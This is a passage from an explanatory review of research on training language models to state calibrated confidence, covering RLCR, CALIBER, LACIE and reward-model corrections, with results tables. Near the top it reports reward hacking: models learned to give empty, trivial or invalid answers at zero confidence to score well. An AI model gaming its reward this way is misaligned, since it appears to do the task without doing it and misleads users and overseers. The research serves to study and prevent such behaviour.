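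p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it lowers the reward unless q equals p, so the best number to state is the true chance of being right. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
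| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An honest model's expected reward is p², which increases with p, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for right answers, this would no longer hold, because the expected reward would be −p(1 − p). That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but zero for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which left both its calibration error and its accuracy at zero.

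Log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, can cause the same problem even when right answers earn a point, because it has no upper limit. If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between zero and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero, so on hard questions it earns more than an honest attempt. In a small guessing game, a model trained with this reward chose an invalid answer nearly every time. Training on real questions didn't produce this behavior, but the model was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier penalty (59.5% against 62.1%).

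### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The model had to reason, answer, analyze in writing what might be wrong, and state the probability that its answer was right. For comparison, they trained another copy that was rewarded only for right answers. They tested both on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, science, math and common sense.

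| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but accuracy fell by about one point. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.69. The comparison copy's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because its confidence was nearly 100% for almost every answer.

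Ordinary reward training hurt calibration only on the unfamiliar questions, although the paper's summary omits this qualification. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points while average confidence, already around 93%, could rise by only about 7 points.

When models were trained on math problems instead, RLCR gave a calibration error of 0.10 on math, compared with 0.26 for ordinary rewards, with almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. RLCR also reduced the error for an OLMo 2 assistant trained on HotpotQA (0.09 against 0.38), but the reduction was smaller for Qwen3-8B (0.23 against 0.36).

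The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the comparison copy to write an analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09. Damani and colleagues also tried giving half a point for "I don't know", which left an error of 0.31. They point out that such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above 50%. Their test was a little unfair to that model, though, since they told it never to abstain and asked for a number it hadn't learned to give.

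An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. On some of these tasks, the RLCR-trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to more than 100%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence once, after the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also has the model state its confidence before it starts to reason, and uses a different target for each number. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds 12 times. The target for its confidence beforehand is 75% in every attempt, because the model has seen only the problem. The target afterward is 100% in the 12 successful attempts and 0% in the other four.

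The researchers trained two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 math problems. They trained other copies from the same starting point with ordinary rewards and with RLCR. The table gives calibration errors on new math problems and on three unfamiliar tests: graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

| Model and test | Before | Right answers only | RLCR | CALIBER |
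|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, math | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30B, math | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

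CALIBER lowered math accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one, compared with ordinary rewards. RLCR lowered math accuracy less, but the larger model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 60% to 43% with RLCR and only to 58% with CALIBER.

The math figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because Finlay and colleagues used the same math questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other three tests don't have this problem. A method can also have a low error without distinguishing the problems it gets right from those it gets wrong. One rival method, which asks for confidence only before reasoning, had an error of 0.023 on math in the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.51. It was right 83% of the time and apparently gave a confidence close to 83% on every problem.

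The researchers swapped the targets to check whether the choice mattered. On unfamiliar tests, the swapped version had a higher error than the original in all six comparisons, including 0.529 against 0.296 for the smaller model on SimpleQA. This supports their argument, but the two versions also followed different training schedules, which could explain some of the difference.

SimpleQA, whose questions cover obscure facts, is the most relevant test for certainty inherited from training text. The smaller model answered only 5% of these questions correctly. Its average confidence was roughly 84% after training with ordinary rewards and 35% after CALIBER, a large improvement but still about seven times its accuracy. However, a model trained to estimate its confidence only on math might misjudge obscure facts for reasons unrelated to inherited certainty.

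CALIBER's confidence estimates before and after answering were also close together. On the unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points after a right answer and fell by 4 after a wrong one. In Xu and colleagues' quiz experiments, GPT-4o's confidence rose far more after it answered. The models and questions differ, but such a large increase is evidently avoidable.

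### Correcting the reward model

RLCR and CALIBER need an answer key, which most requests in preference training don't have. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high confidence scores, and they propose two remedies that work without an answer key.

One remedy retrains the reward model. The researchers add a high and a low confidence score to copies of each response, then train the reward model to favor the high score on responses that raters preferred and the low score on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how its scores are used. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1), obtains a score r for the rest of the response, and compares r with a running average of recent scores:

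adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

A response that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

These are the calibration errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.208 | 0.093 | 0.461 |
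| Ordinary preference training | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.425 |
| With the retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.399 |
| With the adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.349 |

Accuracy stayed within two points of the level reached with ordinary preference training. But the adjusted reward did not make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stayed at 0.58 on CommonsenseQA and fell on the other two datasets, so most of the improvement probably came from the model stating lower confidence overall.

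The formula helps explain this because, for any given response, the adjusted reward changes linearly with s, the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%. With a Brier penalty, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A response can also score above average without being correct.

In the table, ordinary preference training lowered calibration error on all three datasets, probably because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues conclude that such training worsens calibration. It did raise the error on grade-school math, where the model was right only about 11% of the time without written reasoning.

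### Rewarding words through a listener

A stated probability can be compared directly with the outcome, but a phrase like "I think it was a Batman movie" can be compared only after someone judges how sure it sounds. Two methods from 2024 solve this problem by rewarding the model based on how its words affect a listener.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had Mistral 7B answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each and express its confidence. Another copy of the model played a listener who accepted or rejected each response. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to go by how the response sounded. They ranked the results as follows:

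right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

They then used direct preference optimization to train models on pairs of better and worse responses. For the Mistral base model, the listener's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The share of questions the model declined to answer also rose, from under 1% to 25%, although no response in the training pairs declined a question.

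Five people then judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, out of nearly 80 answers from each. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (31 and 30). The test is small, but it measures whether users can tell which answers to believe. On TruthfulQA, which was not part of the training, the model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Training it only to prefer right answers raised the score to 0.39.

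The original model sometimes expressed confidence the way a person would. It said it was sure of the month of the Pearl Harbor attack because it remembered reading about it in school. A language model has no school memories, so this is a clear case of borrowed phrasing. After training, the model answered the same question with "100%" and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." That phrasing is just as human, so the training seems to have changed when the model sounds sure more than where it gets the phrasing.

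Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model summarize them, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. After learning to imitate these summaries, Llama 2 wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used them to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was, in essence,

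log(probability the reader gives to the right answer).

The model's reward is −0.5 when a reader assigns 60% probability to the right answer, and −3.0 when the reader assigns it 5%. Deliberate nonsense earns a low reward because it leaves the reader with little chance of choosing the right answer.

Readers of these paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only to be accurate, and were right at least as often. This held for both human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The model that wrote these paragraphs also stated better calibrated confidence in biographies, which it had not been trained to write.

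Some of the model's higher accuracy in the biographies came from vaguer claims. In one example, it gives 75% and 50% for details of Rory Byrne's career designing racing cars, but uses "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. Band and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the expressions the model learned are plain percentages. Their results are therefore less informative about words like "probably", which are easier to misunderstand.

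### Prompts instead of rewards

Some of the improvement in wording is possible without training. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts that describe metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell when one is likely to be wrong, and ask the model to hedge accordingly. With a simple request to express uncertainty, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 on how well its wording matched the consistency of its answers. The best of these prompts raised the score to 0.73. Removing the description of metacognition weakened the result.

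The model could evidently match its wording to its uncertainty better than it did when simply asked to. But this measure tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a model can score well by repeating a misconception without hedging.

More recent evidence suggests that training a model to use words like "probably" accurately in one subject, such as trivia, may not make it use them more accurately in another, such as medicine. Liu and Cohan found that all 13 models they tested used such markers less consistently across question sets than within one. For GPT-5, the confidence associated with a marker was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set, and by more than twice that on other sets.

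### Open questions about lasting gains

Training a model to give more accurate confidence scores doesn't guarantee that its sentences will convey the right level of certainty. Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues always asked for confidence in a separate field, so a model could satisfy their reward by writing "He was born on 3 July" and then "0.05", which wouldn't help a user who sees only the sentence. LACIE rewards the wording itself, but its prompt also asks for confidence. Band and colleagues come closest to ordinary use, since they asked only for a paragraph on a topic and the model added its confidence unprompted. A useful next test would be to remove the confidence field from an RLCR model's prompt and see whether its answers contain more hedges where it is likely to be wrong.

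It is also unclear how well the gains survive further training, since these experiments measured the models immediately after calibration training. Damani and colleagues trained a comparison copy with ordinary rewards, without asking it for a confidence number, and its stated confidence still rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. If ordinary rewards have this effect on a base model, they may also have it on a calibrated one. A developer could train for calibration last, or keep the Brier penalty whenever answers can be checked, but the penalty would not cover advice, essays or most conversation.

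Successful training doesn't show where the overconfidence came from. Qwen2.5-7B already overstated its confidence by about 53 points on HotpotQA before Damani and colleagues gave it any rewards, so their reward training could not have caused that excess. Their method, RLCR, still removed nearly all of it. The same penalty for inaccurate confidence would work whether the model had copied its certainty from people in general, picked it up from better-informed writers, or learned it from another assistant's answers in the pretraining text.

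RLCR may have done more than teach the model to report doubts it already had. The researchers trained a separate model of the same size to judge the comparison copy's answers, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.66. A simple readout of the copy's internal activity reached only 0.55. The answers contained signs of error, but the model may have had to learn to recognize them.
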